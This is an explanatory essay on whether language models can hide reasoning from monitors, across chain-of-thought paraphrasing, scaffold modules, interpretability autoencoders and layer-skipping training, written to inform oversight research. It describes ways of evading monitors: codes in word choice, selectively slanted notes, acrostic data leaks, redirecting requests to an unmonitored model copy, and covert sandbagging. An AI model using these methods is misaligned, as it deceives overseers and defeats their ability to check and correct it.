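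The scores are also uncertain. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes the limits of using a language model as the judge. Different judges give different scores, and a judge may penalize Chinese words that make sense in context. Jozdien received similar feedback that the judge had marked down some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

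### What it would take to reason in secret

Steganographic reasoning makes several demands on a model at once.

A commenter argued that a model's choice among eight adjectives like "robust" and "reasonable" could carry 3 bits of information, and that punctuation and spacing offer more room. The writer and the reader of such a code need to share a convention. This is fairly easy within one chain of thought, because the same model writes the text and reads it back, while separate modules would have to agree on a code across calls. But the writer and reader already have a shared convention in English. 1a3orn argues that choosing "robust plan" over "reasonable plan" carries information through the ordinary meanings of the words, so a model has little reason to develop a second meaning that ignores the first.

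Paraphrasing the text before the model reads it again can limit how much reasoning the wording hides. When Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested this in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, even the best codes they had built could carry no more than 3 bits per kilobyte under the right conditions. A model following the five cups, which can stand in 120 different orders, needs log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits after each instruction. At 3 bits per kilobyte, this takes about 2.3 kilobytes, or nearly 400 words, for every step. A single preference, such as which of eight bus manufacturers to favour, would fit into fewer than 200 words. So paraphrasing could make hidden reasoning very slow and still let a short hidden message through. A newer model might also find better codes than the ones Roger and Greenblatt built.

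Hidden reasoning also takes computation. At each step, the model has to recover the last hidden result from the wording, work out the next one, and choose words that encode it while continuing a believable argument about something else. Suppose again that a model has sixty layers and each step of a problem takes ten. If decoding and encoding also take ten layers each, the model can do four steps per forward pass instead of six, and it still has to compose the cover text.

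Experiments with ciphers suggest that models do reason less well when they have to disguise their reasoning. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* notes that Guo and colleagues (2025), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models struggle to reason in ciphered language. Steganography should be even harder, because the text also has to look innocent. But the finding is about 2025 models, and Astra can do far more than they could in a single forward pass.

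The one-week project tested milder restrictions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to reason in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary or in numbers alone, and the researchers deleted any text that broke the rule. The models nearly always did better with restricted reasoning than with none. The exception was reasoning in numbers on multi-hop questions, where they often gave an intermediate number as the answer. Qwen2.5-7B did better when it reasoned in emojis than when it answered immediately, and blocking all non-emoji tokens made almost no difference.

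The emojis were probably not a code for the solution, though. The researchers found little sign that chains with meaningful emojis led to better answers than chains with meaningless ones. They think almost any text, like filler, gives the model more positions to compute in. They also think translating thoughts into an unfamiliar form competes with solving the problem. If so, the model was reasoning in its activations, and the text contained no hidden reasoning to decode.

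Even a model that could meet all these demands would learn the skill only if training favoured it. Rewarding correct answers favours whatever reasoning works, whether or not people can read it. Penalising length favours shorter text, a change that readers can see. Penalising what a monitor finds in the chain of thought, which Lanham warned about, creates the clearest pressure to conceal reasoning.

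Schulz also describes less direct pressures. If developers correct only the misbehaviour that their monitors catch, the remaining misbehaviour will be the kind that monitors miss. Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier style of writing. This discourages gibberish but may not discourage hidden meanings in normal-looking text. Schulz thinks a model that decided for itself to hide its thoughts would probably begin by drifting visibly from ordinary language, because a code is easier to invent if it does not have to look like ordinary text.

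Researchers have had some success training or prompting models to conceal their reasoning, but according to Schulz, as of October 2025 nobody had shown a model doing so to a significant degree without such training or prompting.

### Rewriting the chain of thought

If the exact wording carries hidden steps, rewriting it should break them. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a score. The model writes a chain of thought and then gives its answer with probability p. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the chain in other words, keeping the meaning and length, and q is the probability of the same answer after the rewritten chain. The score is

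(log q − log p) / −(log q + log p).

The score is close to 0 if rewriting the chain of thought barely changes the probability of the original answer, and it approaches −1 as that answer becomes impossible. When the model is nearly certain of its answer, even a small change in that probability moves the score a lot. A fall from 99% to 95% gives −0.67, almost as low as the −0.74 for a fall from 90% to 50%. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not measure how much reasoning is hidden in the wording.

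Liu and colleagues checked the score by training versions of a small open model to have known faults, including one that reasoned in a fixed code. They used three kinds of puzzle that a model of similar size could rarely solve without written reasoning. The score distinguished the coded version from the original, but the signal was clearest early in training and tended to fade later. A single test at the end of training could therefore miss a code that an earlier test would have caught. The team also had trouble teaching the model to use the code without losing accuracy, which again suggests that encoding reasoning makes a model perform worse.

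Tests on models that nobody had taught a code have found no sign of one. In 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues, paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes a later test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers paraphrased 10,000 correct chains of thought about mathematics problems and trained a model to imitate the paraphrases. If the original wording had contained hidden steps, training on the paraphrases should have hurt the model's performance, but it did not. Two comparison conditions did poorly, which the researchers took as evidence that the reasoning was necessary and did more than give the model extra room to compute.

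A more direct test would paraphrase each part of a chain as the model writes it, so that the model never reads its own wording. This is hard to do fairly, since a model may fail the test just because the text looks unfamiliar to it, even if it hides no reasoning in its wording. In an exploratory experiment, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 7%.

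Passing the test also doesn't prove that the text contains no hidden reasoning. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* distinguishes codes in the choice of words from codes in the meaning, and a good paraphrase leaves the second kind intact. If the researcher in the bus scaffold signalled a preference by which facts it mentioned first, a paraphrase that kept the order would keep the signal. A model trained with a paraphraser might also learn a code that survives paraphrasing. Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If performance stays the same, that is some evidence that the model was not relying on a code in its wording.

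### A mathematics problem inside a programming task

OpenAI tested Astra more directly by telling it to keep secret some reasoning that it had to write down. While Astra worked on a software task, it also had private instructions to solve an unrelated mathematics problem and leave the answer in its code without a monitor noticing. The monitor did not see these instructions. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it could not solve them without writing out its reasoning.

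GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some of the problems, although it can usually solve them when they are its only task. Astra solved them alongside the programming, but could not hide that it was doing so. A monitor that could see its reasoning and actions, and was told to look for any "irrelevant math task", detected the work every time. OpenAI concludes that its monitors would probably notice if Astra did complex harmful reasoning that requires a chain of thought. If so, the risk of evasion lies mainly in tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

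This is the best evidence so far that a leading model cannot reason steganographically, because Astra had an incentive to hide its working but also needed to write it down. The monitor had an easier job than most overseers would, because it was looking for a known kind of reasoning, and mathematics stands out in a programming task. If the planner in the bus scaffold were trying to favour one manufacturer, its secret reasoning would be about prices and suppliers, just like its honest reasoning, and an overseer would not know in advance what to look for.

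The monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its chain of thought, so the chain of thought may not have revealed the work in every case. For example, Astra might have used a tool for a calculation, which a monitor could notice without reading any reasoning. The perfect detection rate therefore applies to monitoring the whole record of Astra's work, and an overseer who sees only the chain of thought cannot count on the same rate.

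Astra can do a lot of reasoning without writing anything. Because of the problems chosen, the test does not show whether it could hide a few hundred tokens of working that it did need to write. That could be enough to choose which of several files to tamper with, although a long plan would not fit.

The test also measures what Astra could do when told to, without special training in concealment. More practice might improve this skill, as it has improved others. A model could also fail such a test on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought looking for deliberate failure caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Schulz had warned that deliberate failure could especially undermine tests of encoded reasoning, since a model that can hide its reasoning could also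 hide that it is holding back.

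## Whether hidden reasoning can build up across the calls of a scaffold

Astra was working alone on one long task when it failed to hide its mathematics. A scaffold splits a task among many calls, and a purpose might carry over from one call to the next even if no call states it.

Suppose the planner in the bus scaffold has the goal of getting the council to buy from one manufacturer, here called Norvik, and writes a list of sub-questions that never mentions it. Later modules receive only that text, because a language model retains nothing between calls (*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey). If the writer favours Norvik two calls later, the preference may have arisen independently, the plain content of the notes may have caused this, or the notes may contain a message that the overseer can't read.

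### Reaching the same purpose in every call

Modules that run on the same model share its preferences, so they may not need to exchange information to act on them. For example, if the model prefers Norvik, several modules could each recommend its buses without communicating. Each call needs something to trigger the preference, such as Norvik's name in a list of bidders, and enough silent reasoning to get from the trigger to an action. That takes almost no steps if training has left the model with a simple preference for Norvik, but if the preference depends on who profits from the contract, every call has to work that out again.

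A scheme that relies on every call reaching the same purpose is fragile. If each call reaches it 90% of the time, independently of the others, four calls in a row all reach it about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and twenty calls only 12%. Calls to one model are not really independent, because similar prompts tend to lead to similar conclusions, so the true figures could be much higher.

No call can resume the previous call's unwritten reasoning, but it may be able to tell from the text how far the scheme has progressed. Someone who takes over a chess game halfway through needs no notes from the previous player, because the board shows the position. If the plan leaves out charging at the depot, which is Norvik's weak point, a writer biased toward Norvik can notice the omission and keep the subject out of the draft. The scheme can then have more steps than any one call could work out, as long as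 each call can work out the next step from the text.

A test called ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how much a model loses when its reasoning doesn't carry over. Models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, through a scaffold called a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Sol also spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game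 from scratch.

Rebuilding a plan from a record of moves is therefore slow and unreliable, at least for games the model has never seen. A simple preference would be much easier to rebuild than a theory of how a game works.

An overseer can make this harder by reducing what the calls have in common. The scaffold could replace the bidders' names with letters to hide which bid is Norvik's, or run the checker on another developer's model. Neither remedy is complete, because technical details may still identify Norvik's buses, and models trained on much the same web pages may share a preference. Giving each module less context also makes its work worse, as Anthropic found when its agents received instructions that were too short.

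### Honest notes that also serve the purpose

Now suppose only the researcher favours Norvik. Norvik is the one bidder whose buses use overhead chargers. In its note to the writer, the researcher reports that the depot already has overhead chargers and that replacing them would be expensive. This is true and relevant, and an honest researcher might have included it. The writer, which has no hidden purpose, reads the note in good faith and recommends Norvik.

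This method requires less of the model than any other. One module has to favour Norvik, and doing its job honestly has to leave it some choice about what to include, which is usually the case. With thirty relevant facts and room for ten, the researcher can choose among about 30 million different accurate notes.

Rewording the note would not remove the slant, because the slant comes from which facts the researcher selected. The checker in the bus scaffold would miss it too, because it compares the draft with the notes, and the notes would support every claim. An overseer has to know what the note left out to see the slant. A second researcher, preferably a different model, could answer the same sub-question, or the checker could search the web itself. Software could also swap the names of two manufacturers in everything the researcher reads. If the researcher then selects facts that favour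 the other company's buses, its selection was based on the name rather than the evidence.

### A second meaning in the wording

The researcher could also hide a message in how it phrases the note. If it can write a sentence in 16 equally good ways, its choice carries log₂(16) = 4 bits, so 25 such sentences carry at most 100 bits. Naming one of eight manufacturers takes only 3 bits. A plan would have to be short, because at 5 bits per character, 100 bits spell out 20 characters, enough for "hide rival prices".

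The real capacity is usually lower, because the wordings are rarely equally natural. Suppose an honest researcher would use one of the sixteen wordings half the time and the other fifteen equally often the rest of the time. A code that keeps those frequencies can carry only about 2.95 bits per sentence, or 74 bits in the whole note. It can carry more if it departs from them, but statistical tests might then detect the change.

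The researcher module's choice among 16 wordings can carry hidden information to the writer module only if the two share a code. There are 16! ≈ 21 trillion ways to match 16 wordings with 16 meanings, and the writer can't decode the choice without information about which one the researcher is using. The modules can't set up a code in plain text without the overseer seeing it. Training the whole scaffold on its results might gradually create one, which is why Ought wanted to avoid that kind of training.

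Two copies of the same model might also use the same obvious convention, such as spelling out a word with the first letters of sentences, but an overseer would probably look for obvious conventions first. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked confidential figures by hiding them in acrostics, image metadata and captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments in a web page's code. For hidden reasoning to build up across a scaffold's calls, a second module would also have to notice the message and decode it without instructions, which is harder than hiding it.

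Rewording each note before the next module reads it removes most of the note's capacity to carry hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt's best codes could carry 3 bits per kilobyte through paraphrasing. At that rate, a 3-kilobyte note (25 sentences of 120 characters each) keeps about 9 of its 100 bits, which is enough to name a manufacturer but too few to spell a two-letter word.

However, the paraphrasing software has to change more than the prose. Redwood Research suggests that a strong paraphraser could take a 20-digit number that doesn't clearly come from anything else in the text and replace it with a different random one. Twenty random digits carry 20 × log₂(10) ≈ 66 bits, as much as sixteen of the researcher's sentences. A paraphraser that reworded the sentences but copied an invented reference number would leave most of the channel open.

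Redwood Research warns that rewording a model's reasoning every few steps takes a lot of computation, partly because the software can no longer reuse its stored activations. This matters less between modules, where each message already enters a new context. Rewording can also moderately lower performance by removing words that express doubt. For example, if "may halve the range" becomes "halves the range", the writer will overstate the claim and the checker won't detect the error.

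### Traits that pass through training

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that text can carry a trait that no reader would see in it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiments, in which a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and then continued lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". Training a "student" model on these numbers sometimes gave it the same obsession. When asked for its favourite animal, the student might reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

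Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher and student had a common origin, which presumably explains why numbers that look meaningless to a person could push the student's weights towards the teacher's trait.

Training on the numbers changed the student's weights, whereas a module in a scaffold only reads the notes, with its weights unchanged. The student also acquired a general disposition, not a specific instruction such as "leave out the rival's prices", and the teacher did not have to intend to pass it on. So these experiments don't show that the planner could send the writer a plan through a list of sub-questions.

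They do matter if developers later train new modules on the scaffold's old notes. A preference for Norvik might then spread to all of them, and each could arrive at the same purpose without communicating. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The later paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service for customers works, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the GPT models.

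### Why text leaves the depth unchanged

A scaffold whose modules exchange only text has the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass, because every token ends a stretch of hidden computation. Redwood Research also applies this to agents that store written memories or replace a long context with a written summary.

This changes if the modules pass on activations. At the earlier example's 6,880 steps per forward pass, four modules that each passed their final activations to the next would have a combined depth of 4 × 6,880 = 27,520 steps. An opaque memory, which stores activations for later calls to read, could allow a much longer chain. If the scaffold answered 200 questions with four calls each, and every call built on what the previous one had stored, the chain could reach 800 × 6,880 = 5,504,000 steps. The planner could then develop a plan in its activations over hundreds of calls,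 and the overseer would see only the plan's effects.

Developers have practical reasons to want such memories. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of methods that work with activations, describes memories that stay available after a model's context is cleared. They take up less room than text, and groups of agents can use them without putting everything into a shared written context.

Redwood Research finds opaque memories concerning, though somewhat less so than COCONUT, which feeds activations back at every step of its reasoning. Redwood also considers an alternative rule that would exclude loops that take only one step a day or a week. The bus scaffold's calls might be minutes apart, so its opaque memory would still count under that rule.

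The depth measure doesn't include ordinary training between tasks, so it would miss a trait that spread through subliminal learning. It also can't rule out a scheme made of many short hidden steps with harmless text between them.

### Writing that helps without giving anything away

OpenAI inferred from the mathematics test that evasion is mostly limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. (In its public summary, the company used the vaguer phrase "lower reasoning tasks".) This kind of scheme challenges that inference. One commentator objected with an analogy. A revolutionary who has no code and knows that the secret police read their notebook can still use it to keep track of train times and food prices, which helps the plot without mentioning it.

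The objection is sound. A harmful task may require a lot of writing, all of it harmless in itself. The planner could openly work out ten years of running costs, which it can't do silently, and then take one or two silent steps to see which sub-question would hurt Norvik. The mathematics test couldn't have revealed this, because the monitor was checking for mathematics and every written step towards the answer was mathematics. OpenAI's limit therefore applies only when a task needs written reasoning that would look suspicious. Whether it applies depends on the longest run of suspicious steps between one harmless written result and the next.

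OpenAI's other tests are more like the notebook. In one, models worked on a real coding task in OpenAI's code while secretly trying to sabotage the company's services, for example by disabling monitoring. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the chain of thought, especially when it had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. In the runs with instructions where Astra succeeded and the monitor missed the sabotage, its chains of thought got longer on average as OpenAI allowed more reasoning. Astra could therefore write at some length without alerting the monitor, though much of the text was presumably about the coding task.

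Writing more also gave Astra more chances to reveal what it was doing. In a test with 40 coding tasks, it had to break out of a restricted environment and switch off a monitoring program. At low effort it often got past the monitor that read its reasoning, but at higher effort it was more likely to mention its actions. OpenAI's inference is right to that extent, since written reasoning still tends to reveal a secret task even when the model doesn't need to mention it.

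A third test shows that a model can complete an attack without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to attack a decoy system and, in some runs, told it that a monitor would read its reasoning but not its commands. The monitor caught every successful attack in the runs without this warning. When warned, Astra wrote far less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks at the highest reasoning effort contained only commands. Astra still did not do everything in one forward pass. Each command and its output are added to the context as text, which an agent can use as notes in later steps.

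The record of actions also gives the overseer the advantage. A monitor that could see everything caught every attack on the decoy, every breakout from the restricted environment, and almost all of the sabotage. In one case it missed, Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented this as a permitted, narrow test alongside real benchmark work. The monitor accepted this innocent explanation, which contained no coded language. A selective note from the researcher could mislead the overseer in the same way.

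### How many hidden steps harm requires

Subramani guessed that deliberately doing badly on a test would take up to about three hops of reasoning, and that hiding this from determined testers, escaping or taking over would take more. The guesses about these harder acts are especially vague because Subramani doesn't know how to do them.

OpenAI's results fit the guess about simple underperformance. When it told Astra to do badly on a set of programming tasks and avoid detection, a chain-of-thought monitor caught none of the cases. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

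The sabotage tests make the harder categories less clear. Redwood Research gives setting up an unmonitored copy of a model as an example of a task that seems to need a long chain of steps. Astra came close to doing this in the case the monitor missed, but it had step-by-step instructions, so somebody else had already done most of the thinking. The number of hops an act needs depends on what the model has been given. In a scaffold, an ordinary plan, a manual or an old note could supply many of the steps.

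The guesses also concern what a model must do within a single call. Over many calls, a model could carry out a long scheme with only a few hidden reasoning steps at a time, if harmless-looking text can carry the results from one call to the next. Nobody has tested how long a scheme a model can carry out this way.

### Astra's games with reasoning set to "none"

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". This could suggest that Astra no longer needs written reasoning even for long tasks. The games require a player to explore, work out the goal and plan many moves ahead, and doing all of this in single forward passes would be extraordinary.

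Astra's scores depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning state between requests and compact long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores on the games ARC Prize has not made public and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
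|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

At the "none" setting, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so most of its success depended on what it could carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize calls the preserved reasoning state opaque because ARC Prize can't see it, but that doesn't make it an opaque memory in Redwood Research's sense. In July, OpenAI said that with the same settings, the software keeps private reasoning messages and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. If Astra's memory works the same way, it is text that outsiders can't read.

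Astra could also work through the game in its visible replies. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* accepts any reply that contains the name of an available move, so a model with its reasoning switched off can still write out an analysis of the game before it moves. Astra could not run a program to do this work, because ARC Prize doesn't give models code execution by default.

Some of the figures suggest that Astra used visible text this way. On the standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and the run with no reasoning cost more. One explanation is that with reasoning set to "none", Astra worked through problems in its replies and notes, which it could keep, while at "low" it did more of that work in private reasoning, which the harness doesn't carry forward. ARC Prize does not report how much Astra wrote, and the higher cost could also come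 from playing more moves. The harness saves complete responses, so whoever runs it could check how much Astra wrote.

The 96.7% shows what a long series of calls can do when each call can read a good record of the earlier ones. It therefore can't be compared with a no-CoT time horizon, where the model has to answer at once.

Astra's notes on the standard harness show what an overseer might find in such a record. ARC Prize describes a compact shorthand that Astra invented, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize could work out that this gives the turn and the player's position, load and direction. But an overseer couldn't tell from the entry whether the player was trying to win or lose, because it would be equally useful for either.

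## Reading the hidden part or making it smaller

The entry in Astra's game notes would look the same whether Astra was trying to win or lose, but Astra's activations would presumably differ. An overseer who can record activations might therefore learn what the text leaves out. Developers can also train models to do less unwritten reasoning, or agree to avoid designs that allow much more of it.

### Turning an activation into text and back

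Lindsey and colleagues traced separate features, which a person then had to interpret. A natural language autoencoder instead describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained these autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

Each autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up the stack. These numbers take the place of a word in its prompt, and it writes a description of them in fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training makes the average error,

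‖h − ĥ‖²,

as small as possible, where h stands for the original activations and ĥ for the reconstruction. A description that lets the reconstructor get close must carry much of the information in h. On a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to people. The two models could develop a private code, just as two modules in a scaffold might. In some early experiments, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. In later experiments, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French.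 Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that enough further training would probably produce a code.

### Changing the description to change the answer

Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description so that rabbits became mice, "habit" became "house" and carrots became cheese. The reconstructor turned the old and new descriptions into two lists of numbers, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the model's activations at that one position:

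h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the size of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This could just mean that adding something mouse-like makes a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random adjustment had less effect. So the descriptions had captured something that influenced the answer but that the model had not written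 down. Small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, though, and it did not seem to occur at all through Anthropic's public service.

### When the description is wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in the verbaliser's output, and further training did not make them rarer. For example, the verbaliser wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

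An overseer can check claims like these against the passage, but can't check a claim about the model's purpose that way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer more than the activations contain. If the planner's activations represented Norvik, overhead chargers and a contract, the verbaliser might produce a story about a rigged tender even though rigging had played no part in the planner's reasoning.

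The researchers therefore use descriptions mainly to suggest explanations, which they test in other ways. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 silently while reading the question, and tracing its features confirmed this. In another, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

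Descriptions can reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down, but they can also miss things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on 16 sets of test questions and tasks, and checked the descriptions at 50 random tokens from each response for signs that the model suspected a test. On ten of the sets they found such signs in more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten the model's own writing showed none. The figure for real coding sessions was 4%. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed its suspicion less often than its own writing did. The choice of layer matters too. In a model trained to have a hidden motive, an autoencoder just below the middle of the stack revealed the motive, while one at a later layer revealed only some of its symptoms.

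The amount of computation required also limits the method. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so reading a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. An overseer of the bus scaffold could check the planner's list of sub-questions but not everything the researcher read on the web. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released autoencoders for some open models, so an overseer who runs one of those models can try the method.

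### Reading the drafts of a diffusion model

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, had an easier object to read. DiffusionGemma, Google's text diffusion model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on the tokens and also a list of numbers for every position. If people cannot read those numbers, the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model on which Google based it. If they can, it is only 1.1 times. (DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger figure is about a third as high in practice.)

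The numbers are more readable than most activations because of how the model makes them. For each position it calculates

s = Σ p_v e_v,

where p_v is the probability it gives to token v and e_v is the list of numbers that stands for that token. The result is a blend of ordinary words, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. Engels and colleagues kept only the words with a probability above 3% and levelled out the rest. The model did just as well on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then looked at what the remaining words were, in replies to 800 ordinary prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% matched or resembled a word that ended up at that position or close to it. The hidden channel was mostly carrying guesses about wording. A monitor that read only the finished text also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4.

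Even so, the order of the reasoning could be hard to follow. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasons. It wrote 9, filled in its reasons, and then changed the answer to 8. Someone who saw only the final text could not tell that the model had written the reasons before it arrived at 8. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In one run it wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it, so a digit that the calculation had needed was missing from the final text.

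Engels and colleagues warn against extending their findings to later models. DiffusionGemma writes long replies one block at a time, and each finished block is readable text. Its design also pulls the hidden numbers towards those of real words. Heavy training on results could weaken the connection between the hidden numbers and real words.

### Can these tools stand in for readable steps?

Redwood Research's rule does not count a blend of words as readable, so DiffusionGemma keeps the higher figure. Redwood Research also excludes text from natural language autoencoders that developers have strongly optimised to encode activations. Otherwise, a model that reasons in activations and converts them into words and back at every step would appear to have low opaque depth.

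This doubt applies to using such text as a model's own working. Autoencoders may still be useful for inspecting a model from outside, where a false description does not change what the model does. Even there, the garbled early runs are a reason not to assume that better reconstruction means better explanation.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, takes a similar view. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps until interpretability can provide a similar level of insight.

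*Neuralese* is a common name for reasoning in raw activations. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests a different kind of rule, under which companies could use any design but could deploy a model internally only if it could not complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the company had. This rule is attractive because it tests the property people care about, and it would settle whether autoencoders are good enough. However, the test works only if the model tries. Astra can do badly on purpose with little risk that a chain-of-thought monitor will notice, so a model might pass only because the testers failed to get its best effort.

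### Rewarding a model for using fewer layers

A transformer normally runs every layer for every token, even when the token is easy to predict. Predicting "-talk" after "walkie" takes little computation, so the model could use the spare layers to prepare something for later. In *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) try to remove that spare capacity.

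A small component after every fifth layer reads the activations and gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, its activations go unchanged to the output. Later tokens that attend to the skipped layers get only these frozen activations, so the model cannot use those layers to store extra work.

Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate its original self while stopping at layers where the next token would have come out much the same. Reinforcement learning then pushes it to stop earlier, with the reward

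R = R_task − λ × (average exit layer) − β × D_KL.

Here R_task rewards correct answers, D_KL measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original, and λ effectively sets the penalty for each layer. Developers can raise λ to favor oversight or lower it to favor performance.

The results so far are small. Pavlova and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, on questions about what characters in a story know and believe. The average share of layers it used fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. The model mostly learned to skip the last layer, and skipped more on a few easy tokens. Accuracy rose from 47% at the start of reinforcement learning to between 55% and 60%, which was better than the original model. This suggests that using slightly fewer layers need not reduce accuracy. It doesn't show that stopping early helps, because practice on the same kind of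 question would probably have raised accuracy anyway.

For the 80-layer model in earlier examples, a 5% saving would mean an average of 76 layers per token. The opaque serial depth would stay at 6,880, because the reward applies to the average and the model may still use every layer on any token. It could save layers on hundreds of easy words and use all 80 at the one place where it decides to leave out Norvik's rival. Pavlova and colleagues expect the method, at the right scale, to reserve deep computation for tokens that are hard to predict, but a harmful decision may well fall on one of those.

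They also left faithfulness for later work. A model with fewer layers per token might write out the reasoning it can no longer do silently. It might also just reason less, or write a neat justification while still deciding in its remaining layers. To tell these apart, researchers would have to run tests such as planted hints before and after the training.

Anwar and colleagues reward the chain of thought for being informative about the output and leave the layers alone. They measure informativeness with mutual information, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce. The method needs no monitor, so the model does not get practice at evading one. They tried it on three models with damaged chains of thought, including one that had learned to compress its reasoning and another that had learned to hide it from a monitor. Monitorability improved in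 all three. An informative chain can still be false. If the writer always praises Norvik's price before recommending Norvik, its reasoning predicts the recommendation perfectly, even if price was not the real reason.

### What shallower modules would cost

A developer can also build modules with fewer layers, as Lanham suggested in 2022. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from the week of Astra's release, describes experiments in which open models with about 1.3 times as many layers had twice the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, halving a model's horizon would mean removing nearly a quarter of its layers, and bringing Astra's horizon in mathematics down from 30.9 minutes to Sol's 3.6 would mean removing more than half (8.6 is about 3.1 doublings, and 1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3). These are rough estimates. According to the essay, the experiments had several confounders,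 and loops probably add less than separate layers do.

A model can recover some of the lost ability by reasoning in text, as the longer chains of thought of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna suggest, and an overseer who can see the extra tokens benefits from them. The extra tokens also cost money and take time, and a customer choosing between two scaffolds may notice only that one is slower.

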